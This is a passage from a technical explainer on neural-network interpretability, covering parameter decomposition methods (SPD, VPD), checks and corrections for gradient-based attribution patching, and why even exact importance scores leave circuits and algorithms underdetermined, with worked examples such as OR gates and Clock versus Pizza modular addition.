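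With the neurons spread over two layers, SPD again found 100 input mechanisms and a single output mechanism that spanned both layers. The subcomponents contributed slightly too much, for reasons the researchers don't understand. SPD also succeeded on a new network with 102 inputs and 51 neurons in three layers, whereas APD had difficulty with more than two layers. Results on the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random starting values, and the researchers grouped subcomponents across layers by hand, using the expected answer. They did not report a test on the network with hand-written weights, which had been the most difficult for APD and had the clearest ground truth.

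### Were the gradients to blame?

SPD's better results don't show that gradient scores caused APD's problems, because several other things changed too. Bushnaq and colleagues list four likely reasons for the improvement:

1. SPD doesn't need to know in advance how many components to keep.
2. Training can correct every subcomponent on every input, while APD adjusted only the selected ones through its output loss.
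3. SPD has no simplicity loss, which had pushed components to shrink.
4. SPD doesn't rely on gradient estimates, whose errors could train the wrong components.

They ran no experiment that separates these reasons, and they also switched to rank-one pieces in single matrices. Goodfire, the AI company that the three researchers joined, mentions APD's sensitivity to settings and the compute it needs in its summary of the change from APD, but doesn't single out the gradients.

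Some of the evidence points to causes other than the attribution scores. The simplicity loss explains the shrinkage even if the scores are accurate. Braun and colleagues attributed much of the shrinkage in the 100-function network to keeping too many components. In the two-layer network, the rank-one limit removed most of the mixing between functions without any change to the scores. Bushnaq and colleagues attributed APD's split of the second matrix to a poorly chosen number of active components.

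The developers tried ablating components one at a time instead of using gradients, mostly on the network with hand-written weights, and found little difference. This also suggests that the linear estimate was not the main problem there. It doesn't show that gradient scores are reliable in general, because single ablation misses redundancy too, and the developers gave no figures. They said that if gradients failed at larger scale, they would try integrated gradients or, more likely, a trained mask, which is the approach SPD takes.

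A controlled comparison would keep SPD's subcomponents, losses and tuning budget, and change only the source of the importances. One version would use the learned predictor. The other two would use gradient attribution and exact single ablation, with the same trained function converting each score to a number from 0 to 1. Researchers could run all three from many random starts on the network with hand-written weights and on a small transformer with saturated attention. If only the gradient version failed, the linear estimate would be at fault. If single ablation failed too, the problem would be scoring components one at a time. If all three worked, APD's other features would be the likely cause.

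There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The closest follow-up, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025), adapted the learned predictor to text. A predictor that uses information from only one position may have to give two occurrences of "bank" the same importance, even if only the second matters for the next word, so the paper's predictor also uses information from other positions.

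For the shared toy models, the fixed number of components and the simplicity loss are better-supported explanations than the gradients. This may not be true for transformers, because their attention can saturate.

### Failures that random ablation misses

Random ablation can also miss important weights. Take the OR function with ten inputs on, whose output falls below 1 only if the ten masks sum to less than 1. Suppose SPD wrongly gives all ten weights an importance of 0. A random draw of the masks has a 1 in 10! chance (about 1 in 3.6 million) of revealing the mistake, compared with 1 in 2 for two weights and 1 in 6 for three. Setting all ten masks to zero reveals it immediately.

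The same thing happens with small errors of opposite sign. Suppose 100 subcomponents are treated as inactive, but 50 of them each add 1 to the output and the other 50 each subtract 1. Random masks typically change the total by about 3 because most of the errors cancel, while removing only the positive ones changes it by 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues found such failures when they tried to apply SPD to language models. Their new method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks but adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging masks the importances allow. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and importances to limit the damage.

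The adversary finds these masks by following the gradient of the error. This is safer than using gradients for scoring, because running the network with the chosen masks shows the actual damage. But the search can still get stuck where the output is flat. In the ten-input OR, the derivative with respect to every mask is zero whenever the masks sum to more than 1, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. A smooth saturated function gives a small derivative, which the optimiser used in training can rescale. The researchers call their search method relatively primitive.

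VPD also adds a loss that penalizes subcomponents that combine unrelated functions. Some rank-one subcomponents did two things, depending on whether the activations pointed along V or against it. The loss grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of times a subcomponent is needed. A subcomponent needed 8 times adds 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25 to the loss, while two needed 4 times each add about 19 together, so splitting lowers the loss.

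### The measured difference in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million outside its word embeddings. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text.

The learned importances take a lot of compute. The predictor is now a transformer that reads activations from the whole network and the whole text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, almost 20 times the number of weights it helps to decompose. APD needed only one backward pass per output to compute its scores, although a language model has a separate output for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

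To measure the damage from ablation, the researchers used the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the ablated one. Random masks gave 0.24 and their standard adversarial test gave 0.93, nearly four times as much, even though VPD had trained against an adversary. A longer search did far more damage:

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
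| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore confidently wrong, although the adversary can fully remove only subcomponents with an importance of 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that, for decompositions trained without an adversary, a search could find permitted ablations with a worse-than-random error. They also compared the main run with one that differed only in lacking the adversarial loss, and found that the adversary helped most when the masks on unimportant subcomponents were close to zero. Training with random masks rarely covers that case, because thousands of independent masks almost always average about ½.

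Permitted ablations noticeably worsen the model's predictions even when no adversary chooses them. With random masks, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 27 per cent of its training compute. When the researchers kept every subcomponent with an importance above zero and removed the rest, the model did as well as the original had after 12 per cent.

Complete robustness may be the wrong goal. Circuits in superposition add a little noise even when the network isn't using them. An unrestricted adversary could make every circuit look important by keeping the noise that pushes the output one way and removing the rest, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. To limit this, the standard test requires the adversary to make the same choices for every text in a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking whether a decomposition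 withstands the ablations that someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model.

They still use gradient attribution to trace how subcomponents influence one another, though they acknowledge that it underestimates influence through a saturated softmax.

### Redundant parts that the decomposition drops

Even with a perfect adversary, a decomposition could drop nine of the ten weights in the OR example, though not all ten. If one weight has an importance of 1, the output stays correct however the other nine change, and setting their importances to 0 lowers the importance loss.

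Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, studied this problem in a variant of VPD that decomposes only what a model needs for chosen inputs. Each matrix gets a catch-all component for everything else. This component stays in place on other inputs, but the adversary can remove it on the chosen ones, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output there without it.

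The method works well when there is a clear answer. For three of the inputs to the 100-function network, it recovered exactly the three expected mechanisms in the first matrix in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition. In a 12-layer language model, the researchers decomposed what the model used to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions in two pairs of subcomponents made the model swap the two abbreviations and barely changed its other predictions. The training losses don't measure whether such swaps work, so this result is good evidence that the subcomponents carry the two associations.

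A small transformer built to study redundancy copies a number from one position to the next, using two attention layers followed by a projection. During training, each attention layer was switched off at random 40 per cent of the time, with at least one always left on, so both layers learned to copy. Either layer is enough to produce the right answer, which makes the output an OR gate, while the projection is always necessary. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents.

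The researchers detected the missing parts by ablating each recovered subcomponent in both the full model and a reduced model containing only the recovered subcomponents. If a subcomponent has a hidden duplicate, ablating it should have little effect in the full model and much more in the reduced one. For example, if the decomposition of OR keeps a and drops b, removing a has no effect in the full model but lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the reduced one. They flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

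The test found signs of missing duplicates in a decomposition of the four-layer model's ability to predict CSS, a language for styling web pages. It found no clear signs in the numpy and pandas decomposition. This is weak evidence that nothing is missing there, because the test works only when the duplicate compensates almost completely. In the numpy case, many ablations did more damage in the full model than in the reduced one, so the two effects were hard to compare.

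Whether the omission matters depends on the purpose. One copy is enough for a short account of how the model can produce an answer. Someone trying to erase a fact needs every copy. If they removed only the recovered subcomponents, the model would still be able to produce the fact. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that decompositions of whole models have the same unsolved problem.

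## Detecting and correcting wrong scores

Checking every gradient score against an ablation would cancel out the compute that gradients save. Other checks need less compute, from one extra run of the network to several hundred, but each misses some kinds of error.

### The completeness gap

The cheapest check sets all the parts to their baselines in a single run and compares the change in the output with the sum of the scores. The difference is the completeness gap, which has two sources:

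gap = (total change − sum of single effects) + (sum of single effects − sum of scores)

The first bracket measures how much the parts interact. The second is the total error of the scores, which is what a researcher wants to know.

| Example | Total change | Sum of single effects | Sum of scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, both inputs on | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
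| Larger of two numbers, a = 3 and b = 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The first example has only one part, so there is no interaction and the gap equals the error. AND has a gap even though both of its scores are right. In the network that returns the larger number, the score for a is too high by 1, but the interaction cancels the error, leaving no gap. The check is most useful for integrated gradients, where a gap means the software used too few points.

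### Randomised weights

Another check that needs little compute is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and compute the scores again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers produced similar maps for trained and randomised networks, so those maps could not show what a network had learned.

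Gradient attribution usually passes the weight-randomisation test because derivatives depend on the weights, but passing doesn't show that the scores are correct. In the network that returns the larger number, randomising the weights would almost certainly change a's score of 3, even though that score is wrong.

### The output along the path

Running the network once with a part set to its baseline value gives that part's exact effect. Ten or twenty more runs, with the part set between its original and baseline values, trace how the output changes and show why the score differs from the exact effect. For the badly misestimated connection that Syed and colleagues examined, this curve was concave. It rose less and less steeply, so the tangent at its start greatly overestimated the rise. The other outliers in that group showed the same pattern.

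The plot for a saturated part is flat near the actual value and steep further away. The plot can't reveal redundancy, because when both inputs to OR are on, the output doesn't change as either one alone goes to zero.

### Exact ablations on a sample

Syed and colleagues compared estimates with exact effects across the connections of their Python documentation model. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531 (R² = 0.27), and they concluded from this that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

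The slope alone doesn't show that the estimates are uniformly too large, because random errors in them would also flatten the line. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the exact effects and the estimates must be about equally spread out.

Scores with a low R² can still be useful for ranking. The same method recovered known circuits better than the one-by-one search, ACDC, on two of three tasks. On the documentation task, using gradients to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than using gradients alone.

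In a larger network, exact ablations are practical for only some of the parts, and researchers usually choose those with the highest scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that the errors in this sample poorly predict the errors in the rest. Using the median error of the highest-scoring neurons to correct the scores of all the unmeasured ones increased the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it in two.

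A better sample covers scores of every size. The neurons in a layer were sorted by the size of their scores and divided into eight equal groups, and the same number was drawn from each. Correcting the scores of the unmeasured neurons by this sample's median error lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same running time to ablate more high scorers. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations because a few errors were very large. The correction only helps if most errors have the same sign, which may not be true in a small network.

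Even a representative sample can miss the worst errors. In one GPT-2 test, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. If four of a network's 144 components have badly wrong scores, a random sample of 20 misses all four 55 per cent of the time. Exact ablation of single components can't detect redundancy, however large the sample is.

### Removing low-scoring parts together

A researcher can look for redundancy by removing all the low-scoring parts at once and comparing the change in the output with the sum of their scores. For OR with both inputs on, the scores sum to 0 but the output drops by 1. Ye's sorting networks showed the same pattern.

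Removing many parts damages almost any network, so the test needs a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed the parts that methods had selected as a task's circuit. Separately, they removed a random set with the same number of each type of component. They counted only the extra damage from removing the circuit as evidence that it mattered. For a Boolean logic task, the selected attention heads and blocks of neurons recurred across examples, yet removing them did little more damage than removing the random set. The same control can show whether low-scoring parts matter less than randomly chosen ones.

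Removing parts together once can still miss effects that cancel, such as when two parts that both score zero have effects of 1 and −1. Kramár and colleagues instead replace a random subset of parts in each of many runs, including each part with probability p. They estimate a part's effect as the average change in runs that replaced it minus the average change in runs that did not, so every run contributes to the estimate for every part.

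They use these estimates to put an upper bound on the size of any effect that attribution patching may have missed. They set aside the highest-scoring parts, then find the smallest threshold θ for which a statistical test rejects, at a chosen confidence level, the hypothesis that some remaining part has an effect of θ or more.

The test assumes that the effects of parts roughly add up, and its estimates are biased when they don't. With both inputs to OR on, removing a matters only if b is also gone, so the expected estimate for a is p, although removing a alone has no effect. This bias usefully exposes the redundancy. For XOR with both inputs on, the expected estimate is 2p − 1. At p = ½ that is 0, so with enough runs the test would wrongly rule out an effect that is really −1. A smaller p reduces this problem but makes redundancy harder to find. In an OR gate with ten inputs on, the expected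 estimate is p⁹, which is 0.002 at p = ½ and one in a billion at p = 0.1.

### A reliability score from curvature

Zhang and Wang propose a score that warns of a bad estimate without any ablation. It divides the curvature term of the Taylor expansion by the estimate itself. For a single number x at distance d from its baseline, the reliability score is

R = |½ f″(x) d²| / |f′(x) d|

For a part with many entries, the numerator is half the curvature along the direction of the patch. Software computes it by differentiating the gradient once more, without building the full table of second derivatives. An R near 0 suggests a good estimate, and an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For x² at x = 3, the estimate is 18 and the curvature term is 9, so R = ½, which is exactly the error divided by the estimate.

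In general, R is only approximately equal to this ratio. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L along the path, then

(1 − α)R ≤ |error| / |estimate| ≤ (1 + α)R, where α = L|d| / (3|f″(x)|)

provided α is below 1. Nobody knows L for a real model. Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at three points on the path, which can only underestimate it. The limit this put on the error left after a curvature correction held for 82 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

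Subtracting the signed curvature term corrects the estimate. If the distance is too large for one correction, the multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps, applies the corrected formula at the start of each, and adds the results. The upper bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K², so using five steps reduces the bound to 1/25 of its one-step value.

The saturated attention head shows the difference between detecting an error and correcting it. At an attention score of 8, R is 4, a clear warning. But the actual error is about 185 times the estimate, and α is over 100, so the bound gives no guarantee.

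| Method, attention score of 8 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.0027 |
| One curvature correction | 0.013 |
| Five steps with curvature corrections | 0.476 |
| Average gradient at the midpoints of five steps | 0.4996 |
| Exact effect | 0.4997 |

One correction barely improves the estimate, but five bring it within 5 per cent. Five plain gradients, each taken at the middle of a step, are even more accurate here and require no second derivatives.

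Using only the curvature of a part's own activation function would take less computation, but this curvature is almost uncorrelated with that of the full network (the correlation was 0.04). When Zhang and Wang used it to correct estimates, the errors exceeded 750 per cent, which is worse than with no correction.

### How well it works in language models

All of Zhang and Wang's accuracy results come from language models. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the spread of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary.

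| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well for names in two of the models, but it removes less than half of the error on factual questions. In Pythia-410M, activations changed so much that a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

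The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the cases where the estimate was off by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all cases, but only 36 per cent of those were off by that much. In another experiment on the same model, the same threshold flagged 7 per cent of components, so a threshold chosen in one setting may not suit another. For the GPT-2 head that detects repeated words, R was 1.32. Correcting the head's score moved it from 27th place to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

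The comparison with exact ablation is less favourable than the one with other estimates. Zhang and Wang tested integrated gradients by moving one head at a time in ten steps, and found it infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, where it would take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. But this procedure converges to the effect of ablating each head alone, which can be measured directly for all 1,024 heads in about 1,024 forward passes.

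The curvature correction saves compute only if it handles many parts at once, as Zhang and Wang describe. But moving all the parts together mixes each part's own curvature with its interactions with the others. For y = a × b at a = b = 1, the gradient scores of 1 and 1 are exact, but a joint correction would change both to ½. Correcting each part separately avoids this but takes two backward passes per part, which is more compute than ablating the part needs. If the published results used joint corrections, the interactions must have been fairly small in most of those models.

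### Why the score reads zero in a ReLU network

The error bound requires curvature that changes smoothly along the path. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative with respect to an input or activation is zero almost everywhere. In the earlier example, ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(b) at a = 1 and b = −1, the score for a is 2 but the effect of a is 1. The reliability score is 0, its best possible value, even though the estimate is twice the effect.

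The multi-step correction still helps because it samples the gradient beyond the bend. With no curvature to add, it is just an average of K gradients, and five steps give 1.2 for this example. But a researcher who corrected only the parts with high reliability scores would never apply the correction.

Another test, for ReLU networks, compares which neurons are on in the original run with which are on after the ablation. For a fixed pattern of neurons on and off, the conditions on a single input or activation are linear inequalities, so the values that produce the pattern form an unbroken interval. If both runs have the same pattern, so does every value between them, and the score must be exact. In the example, the first neuron switches off, which identifies the source of the error. The test requires running the ablation, so it can explain errors but doesn't save compute.

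### Correcting saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues correct the two common causes of false negatives separately. To correct for saturated attention, they recalculate the softmax exactly after replacing a query or key, then multiply the change in each attention weight by the derivative with respect to that weight. This gives the exact effect of 0.4997 in the two-position head because everything after the softmax is linear. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components on a factual prompt.

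GradDrop addresses cancellation between paths by repeating the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. If two paths cancel, blocking one of them reveals the other's effect. The method then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1.

GradDrop's score is better for finding parts that matter than for measuring their effects. For y = 10x − 10 ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 1, the plain score is 0 and the effect is 1. If x is the output of one layer, the ReLU neuron is in a later layer, and no other layer is involved, then blocking the neuron's layer gives an estimate of 10, and every other estimate is 0. GradDrop's score is therefore 10/(L − 1), which is 10 in a two-layer network and 0.29 in one with 36 layers. Both scores are nonzero, so GradDrop detects x, but measuring its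 effect still requires an exact ablation.

Zhang and Wang tested their own implementation of the two fixes on Pythia-410M. The fixes reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, but the error was only 1.0 per cent with the curvature correction. However, they scored the heads' outputs, not the queries and keys that the softmax fix is designed for.

### Changing the backward rules

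Another approach replaces the derivative with a different quantity throughout the network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapt layer-wise relevance propagation to patching. They multiply the change in an activation by a coefficient from a modified backward pass, which treats some quantities as constants:

| Operation | Treated as constant |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | The factor that rescales the stream |
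| Smooth activation function, x × Φ(x) | Φ(x) |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Product of two signals | Half of the product |

These rules aim to preserve the total score from one layer to the next.

Normalisation shows why this can help. The function x / √(x² + 0.01) is almost flat at x = 2, where its value is 0.999. Gradient × input therefore gives a score of 0.002, even though setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.999. Treating the square root as a constant gives the correct score of 0.999. This effectively replaces the slope of the tangent with the slope of a straight line from zero to the actual value. For a single operation, that slope gives the exact change in output when the baseline is zero, but generally not when the baseline is an activation from another prompt.

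Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. Its scores for the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Improvements were smaller for attention outputs. The method needs no more passes than attribution patching.

The attention rule gives a score of zero to any part that affects only where a head attends. In the saturated two-position head, it would give the attention score an attribution of 0, which is even worse than the gradient's 0.0027. In a plain ReLU network, the basic rules change nothing, because a ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and treating that factor as constant gives the ordinary derivative. The method would therefore repeat every gradient error in the small ReLU networks.

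### Errors in a changed rule

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, examined AttnLRP, a related set of rules that divides the score of a product equally between its factors. They considered y = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with values of 2, 3 and 4:

| Calculation | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|
| Equal split of (x₁ × x₂) × x₃ | 6, 6, 12 |
| Equal split of x₁ × (x₂ × x₃) | 12, 6, 6 |
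| Exact ablation | 24, 24, 24 |

Moving the brackets changes the scores but not the function. Gradient × input matches exact ablation here, as it did for the chain of three weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' rule for products makes the same kind of equal split. It suits two factors that come from one source, as when one input produces both a query and a key. In that case the plain gradient gave a score of 360 for an effect of 180, and halving the score corrects it.

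You et al. then trained two small attention networks without softmax on images of digits. The networks computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.07 and −0.07 with the scores from exact pixel removal. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with exact removal, so scores can be consistent between equivalent networks and still be inaccurate.

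The softmax rule causes a separate error. AttnLRP passes part of the score back through the softmax using a linear approximation. When You and colleagues instead treated the attention weights as constants in BERT, a language model, the correlation with exact removal rose from 0.22 to 0.52 on short movie reviews, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on longer ones. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers.

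Methods that change the rules can also select very different components from those that average gradients. Li and Subramani compared Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method with integrated gradients on six tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.36 between the methods' scores. The circuits from the two methods for the same task shared 23 per cent of their combined components, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. At least one of the methods must therefore predict the effects of single ablations poorly, although the comparison can't show which.

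### A procedure for small networks

In a small network, a researcher can ablate every part and so doesn't need to guess which scores to trust. The following steps cover the main failures:

1. Choose the output measure, the baseline and a set of inputs. Use the same baseline for scores and ablations. Avoid a measure that is at its minimum in the unmodified network, such as KL divergence.
2. Compute the score and the exact effect of every part on every input. Compare the signed values before averaging.
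3. Where the two differ, plot the output along the path to the baseline. In a ReLU network, also list the neurons that switched on or off. If an input or activation's score is wrong and no neuron switched, there is a mistake in the code.
4. Rank the parts by their exact effects. The gradient scores are still useful for judging how the method might perform in a larger network of the same kind.
5. Ablate every pair of parts and compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. A network with 20 parts has 190 pairs, and one with 100 parts has 4,950.
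6. Remove all the parts with small effects together, then random subsets of them at several values of p. Pairs are not enough, because redundancy can involve three or more parts.
7. Start again with every part at its baseline and restore one at a time. Both directions are necessary, because this one finds the inputs to OR but misses those to AND.

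## What an accurate score leaves undetermined

Even if every score equals the effect of removing the corresponding part of the network after these checks, the scores may still fit several circuits, several interpretations of one circuit, or different algorithms.

### More than one circuit fits

Suppose a network has twenty parts that each add 1 to a total, and it answers "yes" whenever the total is at least 10. Each part gets an exact score of 1, and the scores add up to 20. But any ten parts are enough for a "yes", so 184,756 circuits of the smallest possible size give the right answer, and some pairs of them share no parts.

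*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that low-overlap circuits can be faithful to the same task in language models too. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some of them must produce almost the same internal result. If the decision has some margin, they also give the same answer. How many circuits qualify depends on how closely they have to match. Requiring a total of exactly 20 leaves only one circuit, the full set of twenty parts. If some parts have negative effects, more than one circuit can match the total, because parts that cancel can be dropped together.

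Redundancy causes a different kind of ambiguity. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two nodes A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. Keeping A alone, B alone or both reproduces the output on every input. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because A and B are interchangeable. Ablation effects don't resolve it either, because ablating either node alone doesn't change the output when X is 1.

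Changing one node in both the network and the candidate circuit does separate them:

| Version, at X = 1 | Output | Output with A set to 0 | Output with B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network throughout. Vigouroux and Sharkey's test for missing duplicates relies on the same comparison. Exact scores can therefore rule out a circuit if the researcher also computes them inside that circuit. In this example, the only circuit not ruled out is the whole network, which would pass any such test, so the researcher learns only that no smaller circuit matches it.

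### Several readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in very small networks trained on Boolean functions, where they could check every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies. In the first, they found a circuit and then worked out which logic gates it implements. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that match its variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

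Neither strategy gave a unique answer. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), several circuits made no errors, single circuits had several interpretations, and single networks matched several algorithms.

Two neurons are enough to show how one circuit can have several interpretations. Another way to write XOR is

XOR = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

One neuron is on for "a but not b" and the other for "b but not a". No valid input turns both on, so the final step could be either OR or XOR, which differ only in that case. The neurons' scores are exact on all four inputs but are consistent with both OR and XOR. Forcing both neurons on gives an output of 2, which neither OR nor XOR can produce. This result supports OR only if the researcher chooses to count anything above ½ as 1.

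### Choosing between two subcircuits

A 2026 forum series called "Which Circuit is it?" tried to settle such a choice in one small network. The network computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each, using tanh, a smooth activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers listed every subcircuit and found several that answered all four inputs correctly. Adding noise to the inputs, or stretching them from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not separate the two best candidates, numbered 34 and 44. In a second network, trained almost without noise, such tests did separate the candidates, but one subcircuit did better with noise and another did better with stretched inputs.

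*Poking and editing the circuits*, the third part of the series, changes the values of individual nodes. When the researchers changed a node that the subcircuit shares with the full network, staying within the node's normal range, subcircuit 34 predicted the network's response slightly better than subcircuit 44 did. Extreme values did not help distinguish the candidates, probably because they pushed every candidate into the flat part of tanh. Changing nodes outside the subcircuits made little difference at normal values, but at extreme values every candidate failed. The researchers conclude that the boundary of a subcircuit leaks. That warning is fair, but almost any connected node can change the answer if its value is extreme enough, so this failure is weak evidence about which nodes normally compute it.

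*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth part, treats the whole subcircuit as one component and mixes values from two runs, a clean one and a corrupted one:

| Test | What the researchers patch | Result if the subcircuit is a good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean values into the subcircuit, in a corrupted run | The right answer returns |
| Necessity | Corrupted values into the subcircuit, in a clean run | The right answer disappears |
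| Completeness | Clean values into everything else, in a corrupted run | The answer stays wrong |
| Independence | Corrupted values into everything else, in a clean run | The answer stays right |

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Subcircuit 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence.

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean subcircuit with corrupted surroundings, but their results can differ because the network recalculates any unpatched node. The sufficiency test fixes the subcircuit's values, so nothing outside can change them. The independence test patches the surroundings instead, so a corrupted node in the first layer can pass a wrong value to the subcircuit's second layer. This probably explains why only the tests that patch the surroundings distinguished between the candidates.

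Subcircuit 34 is defined by its nodes, and several choices of connections between those nodes also give perfect answers, all with the same scores. If the researchers patched only nodes, as their description suggests, the scores had to match, because patching a node replaces the value its connections would have given it. The series proposes looking at the weights instead. That may help with connections, but redundancy is still a problem, as the weights of the OR gate showed.

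It is also unclear whether 34 is the right answer, because the series has no ground-truth mechanism to compare its winner with.

### Different parts or different mechanisms

Language models have the same ambiguity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Zero ablation and resampling also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so a score can be exact for one baseline and useless for the other.

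Two circuits with different parts may carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study that followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components sometimes changed, but the algorithm stayed the same and tended to recur in models of different sizes. If that is typical, the lack of a unique circuit matters a lot for editing particular components and much less for identifying the algorithm.

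Alternative circuits can't be assumed to do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the functions of the alternative circuits it found and concluded that they were not interchangeable.

### One function, two algorithms

Modular (clock-style) addition is the best-known case of one function with two proposed algorithms. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Model A gives every position the same fixed attention, while Model B has ordinary attention. Both models learned to place the numbers around circles, with number t at angle wt, where w sets the spacing. Each model uses several circles with different spacings, but the formulas below describe just one.

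The Clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying the coordinates of the two points. It gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the summed angle. The network then has to double that angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The resulting score is

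|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, so one circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. Model A partly makes up for this by combining circles. It was right 32.8 per cent of the time with only its most important circle, and 91.4 per cent with three circles.

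Exact importance scores reveal very little of this. In an ideal Clock with one circle, the output for the correct answer is 1. Removing either number's point lowers it to 0, so gradient attribution is exactly right to give each point a score of 1. The two scores sum to 2, while removing both points lowers the output by 1. All of these figures are the same for an AND gate with both inputs on, so they don't indicate that the Clock uses circles or angles.

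The directions of the gradients are much more informative. In the Clock, the gradient with respect to a's point points at the angle w(c − b), and the one with respect to b's point at w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)). On a 12-hour clock, this is 1 when a and b are equal, 0 when they are three hours apart and −1 when they are opposite, and it averages 0 over all pairs. In the Pizza, everything after the first step depends only on the midpoint, so the same small change to either point has the same effect. The two gradients are therefore identical, and their similarity is always 1.

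Zhong and colleagues call the average similarity "gradient symmetricity" and estimated it from 100 random combinations of a, b and c. They also measured "distance irrelevance", which uses only the scores of correct answers. It is the average spread of those scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value means the difference explains most of the variation, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor.

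| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Clock, one circle | 0 | undefined (all correct answers score 1) |
| Model B | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Ideal Pizza, one circle | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.17 |

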